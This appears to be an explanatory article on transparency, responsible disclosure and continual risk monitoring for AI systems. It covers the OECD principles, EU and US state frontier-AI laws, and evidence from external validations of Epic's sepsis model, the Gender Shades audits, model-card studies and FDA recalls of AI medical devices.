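# Transparency, Responsible Disclosure and Continual Risk Monitoring for AI Systems

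## What transparency, responsible disclosure and continual monitoring mean

Transparency, responsible disclosure and continual risk monitoring are duties that international bodies, and increasingly legislatures, place on organisations that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Transparency means giving people the information they need to understand a system, use it properly or challenge it. Responsible disclosure means different things in AI policy and computer security, but both meanings concern who reveals what, to whom and when. Continual risk monitoring means measuring a system's performance and harms throughout its use, and acting on the findings. Much of the shared vocabulary comes from a 2019 text of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries.

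Knowledge of an AI system can be divided among several parties. Suppose a company sells hospitals software that uses patients' records to score each inpatient's chance of a sudden decline in the next day from 0 to 100. The company is the provider, which develops the system and makes it available. Its engineers know whose records they trained the software on, how it performed in tests and for which patients it performed worst. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Its staff know that they set the alarm to sound at 70, and that one ward enters blood results several hours late. The nurse who reads the score is the user, and may know only that red means "call a doctor". The patient is the affected person, someone the system produces an output about that matters to them, and may not know that the score exists.

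None of these people can judge the score alone. The company cannot tell whether the alarms are right unless the hospital reports what happened to the patients. The hospital needs to know who was in the training data to tell whether its own patients resemble them. A patient kept off the watch list by a low score cannot object if nobody told them about the score.

### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD Council adopted it on 22 May 2019, rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024, partly to account for generative AI. The OECD (2019) counted 42 signatories at adoption, made up of its 36 members at the time and six other countries. It now counts 47.

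The OECD recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally binding, though governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to implement it. Such commitments can still shape law. The OECD pointed out in 2019 that its earlier privacy guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The OECD defines "AI actors" as those who play an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, which includes deploying or operating it. "Stakeholders" are all those the system involves or affects, directly or indirectly. The software company and the hospital are therefore AI actors, while the patient is only a stakeholder. AI actors bear the duties of transparency and accountability.

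Principle 1.3 concerns transparency. AI actors should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems" and provide meaningful information, suited to the context and the state of the art, with four aims:

- to give people a broad grasp of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fall short;
- to make people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, including at work;
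- where feasible and useful, to explain plainly the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that those affected can understand it;
- to enable people whom an output harms to challenge it.

The OECD's 2024 revision no longer specifies what information people should receive to challenge an AI system's output. Under the original wording, they were to have "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind the decision. The current wording still says they should receive information for a challenge, but the plain information is now meant to help people understand the output. It also covers the sources of the data and should be provided only "where feasible and useful".

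In its commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD narrows the duty further by asking for disclosure in proportion to the importance of the interaction. Disclosure does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. The OECD also concedes that reducing a model to few enough variables for people to follow may make it less accurate, and that the added cost of explanation may weigh most on small firms. An organisation might instead give the main factors in a decision, or explain why two similar-looking cases came out differently. For the hospital patient, that could mean hearing that normal oxygen and blood-pressure readings kept the score low. Each of these qualifications is sensible, but together they let the organisation that holds the information make the first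 judgement of what is "meaningful".

Under Principle 1.4, systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, so that they "function appropriately" in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety or security risks. In 2024 the Council added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. At the hospital, the wards would need both an off switch and another way to monitor patients once the alarms stopped.

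Under principle 1.5, AI actors are accountable for the "proper functioning" of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles. The Council did not define proper functioning, but it did set out what accountability involves. AI actors should ensure traceability, which means keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyse the system's outputs and answer questions about them. They should also manage risks systematically and continually in every phase of the lifecycle, working with suppliers and users where appropriate. These risks include harmful bias and threats to safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property.

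In 2019 traceability and risk management were part of the safety principle, 1.4, and the accountability principle, 1.5, was a single sentence. The Council moved them to 1.5 in 2024 because it considered accountability the most appropriate place for them. The practical content changed little, but organisations now keep traceability records so that they can answer for how a system works, whereas before they kept them to help make it safe.

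The wording of the risk-management clause was "on a continuous basis" in 2019 and is now "on an ongoing basis". Neither version contains the word "continual". The more familiar phrase, that potential risks "should be continually assessed and managed", appears in a plain-language summary, the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019). The center is a research institute at Harvard University, and two of its staff sat on the OECD's expert group. None of these wordings specifies how often anyone must measure risks or what result should lead to action.

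The Council also described its five principles as "complementary" and asked governments and AI actors to consider them as a whole. It did not present transparency, disclosure or monitoring as preconditions for proper functioning. That stronger claim needs a separate argument.

### Two senses of responsible disclosure

In principle 1.3, responsible disclosure means that a provider or deployer tells the people around a system what they need to know. In computer security, it means that an outsider who finds a weakness in someone else's product tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Specialists also call this "co-ordinated vulnerability disclosure", and Wikipedia's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* gives "responsible disclosure" as a synonym.

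Security researchers have disagreed for years about what counts as "responsible" disclosure. Bernat (2021), in *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment*, a report for the OECD, distinguished four options for someone who finds a vulnerability. The finder can tell nobody, or can tell the whole public at once without consulting the maker, which is called full disclosure. The finder can also pass the information, often for money, to someone who has no part in fixing the problem. The fourth option is limited disclosure, in which the finder informs the maker or a trusted intermediary, or gives the public a few details once a remedy exists. Bernat found general agreement that even well-meant publication can increase risk, because attackers read it too, and concluded that limited disclosure appears to be the best approach.

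Keeping a vulnerability secret also carries risks. Bernat cited research by Herr, Schneier and Morris, which found that other people independently rediscovered 13.9 per cent of vulnerabilities within 60 days, and 20 per cent within 90. The maker may also ignore a private report, which experts told the OECD is common. In 2017 a researcher told the social network MySpace about a flaw that let an attacker log in to any of 3.6 million active users' accounts. After three months without action, the researcher described the flaw in a blog post, and the company fixed it within hours.

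Later guidance put duties on both researchers and organisations. According to *Good Practice Guidance on the Co-ordination of Digital Security Vulnerabilities* (Bernat, 2023), researchers should report to the responsible organisation first and as soon as possible, do no more than they need to demonstrate the problem, and allow a reasonable time for a response. The organisation should be ready to receive reports, including unsolicited ones. The guidance does not specify how long a researcher must wait before treating an organisation as unresponsive.

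The two senses can conflict over a single fact. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase in a nurse's notes lowers the risk score. Principle 1.3 favours telling the hospital's staff and patients. Security practice favours telling the company first and delaying public disclosure, so that nobody can exploit the phrase before it is fixed. The case for waiting is strong where an attacker could profit, but much weaker where the fault harms patients by accident, because secrecy then does not protect them and leaves nurses without a warning. For AI systems, a less ambiguous name for the security practice is flaw disclosure, which means the whole process by which outsiders report faults and the provider responds.

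### The lifecycle, and the difference between a model and a system

The OECD's current list of AI lifecycle phases includes planning and design, collecting and processing data, building a model or adapting an existing one, testing and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. These phases often repeat and need not come in that order. The 2019 list had only four phases and did not include retirement or adapting an existing model. Adaptation matters for responsibility because a company that tunes another firm's model for hospital use becomes an AI actor with its own duties.

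Monitoring after deployment is more pressing because AI systems can change once they are in use. When the Council changed the definition of an AI system in 2023, it took into account that some systems continue to evolve after design and deployment. Many others change because someone alters the parts around the model.

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Training sets its numerical parameters, or weights. The deployed system also includes the software and settings around the model. In a chatbot, these include standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and routing software that chooses which of several models answers a request. In the hospital, they include the feed from patient records, the alarm threshold and the display on the ward.

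Changing any of these parts can change the system's behaviour, even if the model stays the same. If the hospital raises its alarm threshold from 70 to 80, nurses will see fewer alarms and some patients in decline will go unnoticed for longer. The company's published results for the model may still be correct, but nurses can no longer use them to judge how many declining patients the alarms will catch. A provider can also replace the model but keep the product's name, and users may not notice until the answers differ.

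Many safeguards also sit outside the model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives examples in its explanation of a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. Its list of possible safeguards includes data cleaning and refusal training, which shape the model, as well as runtime guardrails on prompts, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, which belong to the system around it. An evaluator who tests the bare model won't learn whether those filters work, and a test of the finished product may not show what the model would do without them.

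Laws do not draw this distinction consistently. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. California's statute, as reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This wording is close to the OECD's definition of an AI system.

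### Which laws bind whom

The main binding rules use different criteria to determine what they cover. The EU's AI Act bases its heaviest duties on how a system is used and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The American state laws use the computing power used to train a model and its developer's revenue as their starting criteria.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The legislators explained that technical standards and national arrangements for supervising and assessing these systems were late. According to the National Law Review, the new date is December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, and August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The delay does not cover the whole Act. The rules for general-purpose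 models apply from August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended articles. The law firm COBALT stressed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It covers "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts training such a model. A developer whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year counts as a large frontier developer and has further duties.

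New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test, which combined computing power with a training cost above $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* puts the revenue threshold at $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the payments-industry outlet The Paypers. Its audit duties for large frontier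 developers begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Whom it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market, wherever they are based | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before that date |
| EU AI Act: Article 50 transparency | Includes providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the Article 50(2) duties of generators already on the market |
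| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of systems for purposes such as hiring, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk products | Providers and deployers of AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with added duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 |
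| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the same class of models, where these are developed, deployed or operating in New York; main duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The hospital's risk score falls into a gap between these regimes. A specialised model trained on patient records would take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The California law also limits catastrophic risk to the foreseeable danger that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion. That doesn't cover a score that overlooks patients one at a time. In the EU, the high-risk duties would apply to the score from August 2028 if it qualifies as a high-risk medical device. A version already on the market before then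 would be exempt until its design changes significantly. If its provider intends it for public authorities, however, the provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

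## Why they are called preconditions, and how far the claim holds

The OECD calls its principles complementary, which leaves open whether an AI system can work properly without transparency or monitoring. Some other international guidance goes further. It treats transparency as often essential to protecting human rights, and thorough monitoring as essential to trustworthiness. A precondition is something that a result cannot do without, though it may not be enough to produce that result. The claim that transparency, disclosure and monitoring are preconditions for proper functioning has three possible meanings:

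- The causal reading is that people do not find and fix a system's errors unless someone discloses information about it and watches its results.
- The evidential reading is that a system may work well in secret, but nobody can know that it does, so nobody has good grounds to rely on it.
- The constitutive reading is that being understandable and open to challenge is part of working properly, so a system that lacks these qualities fails however accurate it is.

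Suppose the hospital's risk score ranks patients almost perfectly, but nobody ever checks it. On the causal reading, it works today, but nobody will repair it when the feed of blood results breaks. On the evidential reading, the nurse has no good reason to trust it even now. On the constitutive reading, it already fails the patient who does not know it exists.

The causal reading would be weaker if someone had repaired a fault without telling the public. The evidential reading would fail if people could know that a system worked without any record of its tests or results. No measurement can settle the constitutive reading, because it is a view about what "properly" should mean.

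### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme, organ-damaging reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the American health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, and Epic described its accuracy in an information sheet.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC measures how well a score ranks patients. If S₁ is the score of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and S₀ that of a randomly chosen patient without it, then

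AUROC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not measure how many alarms are correct, which also depends on the alarm threshold and how common sepsis is.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of a sepsis prediction tool, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients outside the development data. They looked back at 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's health system in 2018 and 2019, McKnight's Senior Living reported. The tool's AUROC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

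Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases. About 12 per cent of its alarms were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Among patients who had not received antibiotics in time, it flagged only 183 sepsis cases, or 7 per cent of the 2,552.

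Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from definitions. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It had also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model can do well under that definition by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

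The case supports the evidential reading and shows how much evidence that reading requires. Hospitals had an accuracy figure, which may have been correct for the question Epic asked, but they could not tell from it whether the model would warn them about patients their doctors had missed. The Michigan researchers complained more generally about confidential performance documents that had not been peer reviewed and might not reflect how such models behave in practice.

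Later tests of the original model also gave poor results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two county emergency departments in Texas that were using the model in 2023. The model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. It was less accurate at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

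Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version at four US health systems while the original model ran silently in the background. The findings were broadly consistent with Epic's own AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. The researchers got Epic's figures from a video call with two Epic employees.

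In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system without showing clinicians the scores. They then checked the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis.

| Test | Stays or visits | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
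|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's figures | Not given | 0.76–0.83 | Not given | Not given |
| Version 1, University of Michigan | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 7–14% |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition | 82% (one definition) | 11% |

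The new version is clearly better, but no hospital could safely rely on another's results. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one health system had to set the alarm threshold at 14 and another at 37. The model also cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which left 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan with no usable warning. Alarms remain frequent, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

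The alarms at the four health systems were live, so they may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the scores hidden, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis. Neither study measured whether the model saved lives.

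None of this evidence had to be public to be useful. A hospital that tests the model privately can learn whether it works there, which is all the evidential reading requires. Publication matters because many hospitals install such tools without testing them and have to rely on someone else's results.

### Whether disclosure leads to repairs

The University of Michigan acted on a fault in the Epic model before its researchers published their validation. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Public disclosure played no part, so the strict causal reading is false if "disclosure" means telling the public. The case fits a narrower version well, in which somebody had to notice the results and tell a person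 with the authority to act.

Public criticism may have contributed to the second version of Epic's model, which came out a year after the Michigan study and addressed earlier complaints about method. But Epic might have replaced the model anyway, so the order of events does not show that the criticism caused the revision.

An older case in facial analysis gives better evidence on publicity. In 2017 the Gender Shades audit tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the maker of Face++) that classified faces as male or female. The software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent their results privately to the companies that December and named the companies publicly the following February.

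*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, the fastest after 66 days and the slowest after 190. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

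This is a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment. Nobody ran the 2017 test on Amazon or Kairos, so their later scores cannot show whether they improved more slowly than the companies it covered. IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit probably caused at least some of the improvement. However, the study cannot separate the effect of publicly naming the companies from that of privately warning them two months earlier, and it covers a narrow task that any paying customer could test.

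The follow-up gave another example of the evidential problem. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 per cent.

Most disclosure is less pointed than a public audit, because the provider just publishes a document and leaves readers to use it. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied model cards, or short reports on a model, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. About 74 per cent of the cards described training, but only 17 per cent covered limitations and 15 per cent covered evaluation.

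Liang and colleagues then tested whether cards change behaviour. They wrote detailed ones for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and used 92 similar models as a comparison group. They divided each model's weekly downloads by its earlier average and calculated

effect = (change in models given cards) − (change in comparison models).

Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 10.6 to 47.5 per cent), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. The researchers suggested that the American Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch.

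Because the researchers added the cards themselves, this design can provide better evidence about cause than a survey can. However, its two batches gave conflicting results, and it measured downloads over three weeks. A longer card might attract people to a model without making them use it more safely. The figures are now four years old, but documentation still appears uneven. In a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while over 80 per cent had nothing on how to interpret its behaviour.

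Medical device recalls come closer to measuring safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device but not to run a prospective trial on patients. Clearance is therefore weak evidence of benefit, a point made in the title of a 2026 article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

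*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43 per cent of those recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty.

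A later analysis found a less certain link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They separated devices that had no clinical study from those whose public documents did not make clear whether there had been one:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
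|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

In these raw figures, devices with missing information did about as badly as devices with no study. After adjustment, missing information was associated with a 39 per cent higher rate of recall, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 16 per cent lower to 252 per cent higher, so the data are compatible with no difference.

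Both recall studies show only an association. A company that skips clinical tests may also design less carefully or sell a riskier kind of product. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a manufacturer can recall a device only after somebody notices a problem. Listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. The researchers suggested that investors' pressure for fast launches might explain this, but wider use and closer monitoring could also produce more recalls.

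Data from Ren and colleagues also offer a rough test of whether public reporting is necessary for correction. The researchers searched an American adverse-event database and safety notices from 18 European countries. Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either source. The search may have missed some matches, and the manufacturers must have learned of the faults somehow. Even so, about half of these recalls apparently happened without a public warning where an outsider would look.

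### When openness is part of the job

The constitutive reading does not depend on any of these numbers. An employer might use a hiring system that independent testers have shown to predict job performance perfectly, but reject applicants without telling them that it exists, what it considered or how to object. Many people would still say that something has gone wrong, even though there are no errors to fix.

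The argument for that view starts from the purpose of the decision. A court that reached correct verdicts in secret, without giving reasons or hearing appeals, would not be doing its job, because part of that job is to answer to the people it judges. The same is partly true of decisions about jobs, loans or benefits. Real systems also make mistakes about individuals, and the person affected often knows the fact that would reveal the mistake, such as that a criminal record belongs to someone else with the same name.

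The argument is much weaker for a sepsis alarm. Its purpose is to get patients treated sooner, and if it does so reliably, it works even for a patient who never hears of it. The hospital may still owe that patient an explanation, especially after a missed warning, but this can be a separate duty that doesn't depend on the alarm having malfunctioned.

The OECD's wording also favours keeping transparency separate from proper functioning. Principle 1.5 lists proper functioning separately from respect for the other principles, which would be odd if proper functioning already included transparency. Including transparency in the definition would make the precondition claim true by definition, which would give a sceptic no new reason to accept it. It would also hide the choice between accuracy and explainability when a simpler, more explainable model is less accurate. The constitutive reading is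 best confined to decisions that people have a right to contest. Even there, it supports giving reasons and a route of appeal but offers little direct support for continual monitoring.

### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Legislators face the evidential problem on a larger scale. They have to decide what to require of the most capable models while the companies that build them hold much of the relevant knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may lock in ineffective policies and regulating too late may leave society exposed to serious harm.

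Their answer, which they trace to an earlier California report on frontier AI policy, is to use the first law to gather evidence for the next. Under California's SB 53, the state trusts frontier developers to design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about their risks and how well their safeguards work. Legislators can use the findings to decide which practices to require, tighten or drop.

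This argument makes disclosure a precondition for good regulation, rather than for an individual system to function. That claim is more persuasive, because a legislature cannot test a company's unreleased models as a hospital can test its own alarm. But the argument depends on the disclosures being verified. Epic's information sheet would have been poor evidence for a rule about sepsis software, even if every number in it were correct. Disclosures also need to be comparable. Dutta and colleagues obtained AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94 from a single set of scores by changing the definition of sepsis, and developers who choose their own measures of risk could produce differences at least as large.

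Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, which shows that the approach appeals to legislators. But the quality of the evidence will become clear only when a later rule draws on the disclosures.

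### Objections to transparency

Critics of transparency have long argued that seeing a system is not the same as understanding or controlling it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford question whether anyone can really open a "black box" and whether doing so would be enough, and they set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. This is a strong objection to expecting accountability from published source code, but a weaker one to publishing results. The Michigan researchers used the Epic model's scores and a record of what happened to the patients to find that it missed two-thirds of cases, without needing to understand its inner workings.

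They also needed time, statistical skill and access to hospital records. *Transparent to whom* makes this the central issue and argues that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a "critical audience". A small hospital with no data team may receive the same documents as a university and be unable to use them. Disclosure to such a hospital is still worthwhile if a regulator or research group can do the checking for it.

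The philosopher Alex John London has argued that in medicine accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. The two Epic models lend his view some support. The original was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum that a person could in principle read term by term. The replacement uses many decision trees and is much harder to follow, but it outperformed the original at all four health systems. The comparison is imperfect because Epic also changed its definition of sepsis and let hospitals tune the new model.

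London argues against making explanation a general requirement, and he seems right about tools like the sepsis alarm. But his argument doesn't justify secrecy about performance. A hospital that accepts a model nobody can explain has even more need of test results, and of monitoring that would show when those results no longer hold. His argument is also harder to apply to a rejected job applicant, who needs to know the reasons in order to contest them.

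Disclosure has limits, and it can also help attackers. That risk justifies reporting some flaws privately first, as in computer security, but not hiding ordinary failures such as missed sepsis cases.

Protecting trade secrets also means choosing who can see the details. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic makes full details of how it developed the second version available to its customers. This protects the company from some of its rivals while informing the hospitals that rely on the model. Patients and independent researchers without a hospital's access don't get these details, so the arrangement works only if customers can and do check them.

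The burden on small firms depends on what they have to disclose. Liang and colleagues needed an average of 40 minutes to write a detailed model card, which almost any firm could spare. A clinical study costs far more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective evaluation, or could grant clearances that lapse unless the maker produces confirming data. The second option would let a small company start selling before it had paid for the full evidence, but patients would bear some of the risk until then.

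### What is necessary, and why it is not enough

The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. Where errors can do serious harm and conditions change, somebody has to compare a system's outputs with what happened, and the results have to reach someone who can change the system or switch it off. Anyone who relies on an accuracy figure also needs to know which version of the system it describes, how the testers defined success and whom they tested it on. A system might work for years without any of this, but nobody would have good grounds for saying that it worked, and a fault would come to light only by luck.

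Public disclosure is usually helpful but not necessary. It becomes necessary when the people who depend on a system cannot test it and no regulator or other trusted body tests it for them. Publicly naming companies probably sped up fixes to facial analysis systems, but there is little evidence that model cards improve safety. Individuals need explanations when they have a right to contest a decision, whether or not those explanations make the system more accurate.

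Even good information may have little effect. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original Epic model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and almost three after the second version appeared, while 95 were using the replacement. Switching takes work. Dutta and colleagues had to match the new version's inputs to their records and train it on about 250,000 past visits before they could test it.

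An alarm also doesn't help if nobody responds to it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It contrasts the model with TREWS, a sepsis warning system that Johns Hopkins University developed with continuing advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a prospective study at several hospitals, TREWS was associated with fewer deaths from sepsis and faster antibiotics. The two systems differed in their training data, their prediction targets and the support hospitals gave them, so no single cause explains the contrast. The commentary gives most weight to clinicians' role in designing TREWS.

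## Deciding what to publish about a system, and for whom

Information about a system helps only people who can act on it, so a provider should choose its readers before deciding what to publish. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend this order because readers face different decisions. Investors decide where to invest, governments decide what to regulate, and researchers decide which dangers to study, so no single report will serve them all.

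### Starting from the reader's decision

A provider can work in four steps. It lists its readers, writes down the decision each of them faces, works out what information could change that decision, and picks a channel that reaches them. For the hospital's risk score, the result might look like this:

| Reader | Decision | Information needed | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, including patients' groups | Whether to support or oppose the score's use | Purpose, where hospitals use it, main results, known harms, a contact | Public web page |
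| Hospital (deployer) | Whether to buy it, and where to set the alarm | Results at several thresholds and by patient group, data feeds it needs, limits of use | Technical documents under the contract |
| Researchers | Whether the published results hold up | Test method, definitions, sample, results for each patient without names | Public methods; controlled access to the data |
| Regulator | Whether to allow, restrict or recall it | Full test records, risk analysis, complaints, design changes | Confidential filing |

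Nurses who act on a score and patients whom it affects need something much shorter, at the moment it matters.

The hardest step is working out which information matters. *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, applies the accounting test of materiality to what companies publish about AI in their financial and sustainability reports. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Companies should leave out information that fails this test, even if it is on a standard list, because needless detail can hide what matters.

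The draft recommendations cover governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. They apply to the company as a whole and do not explain how to report a test. On governance, for example, Partnership on AI expects few readers to want a long description of internal committees. It suggests that companies explain who on the board is responsible for AI and which events are reported to them. Wallace works for the organisation and Allison-Hope consults for it, so their essay is not independent support for the draft.

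Materiality also depends on whose decision the information could affect. A fault that harms 20 patients a year may be too small to affect the company's share price, but it could determine whether a hospital buys the product. Partnership on AI therefore separates financial materiality, which concerns investors and lenders, from impact materiality, which concerns people, society and the environment. The company makes the first judgement in both cases. It can make that judgement easier to check by recording which readers it considered for each item it leaves out.

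Partnership on AI matched eight types of report to six audiences. It rated model and system cards as primary reading for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but not for investors or civil society, which it also expected to make only limited use of incident reports. These ratings describe how people generally use reports, and a group may make little use of a report because it lacks access to it.

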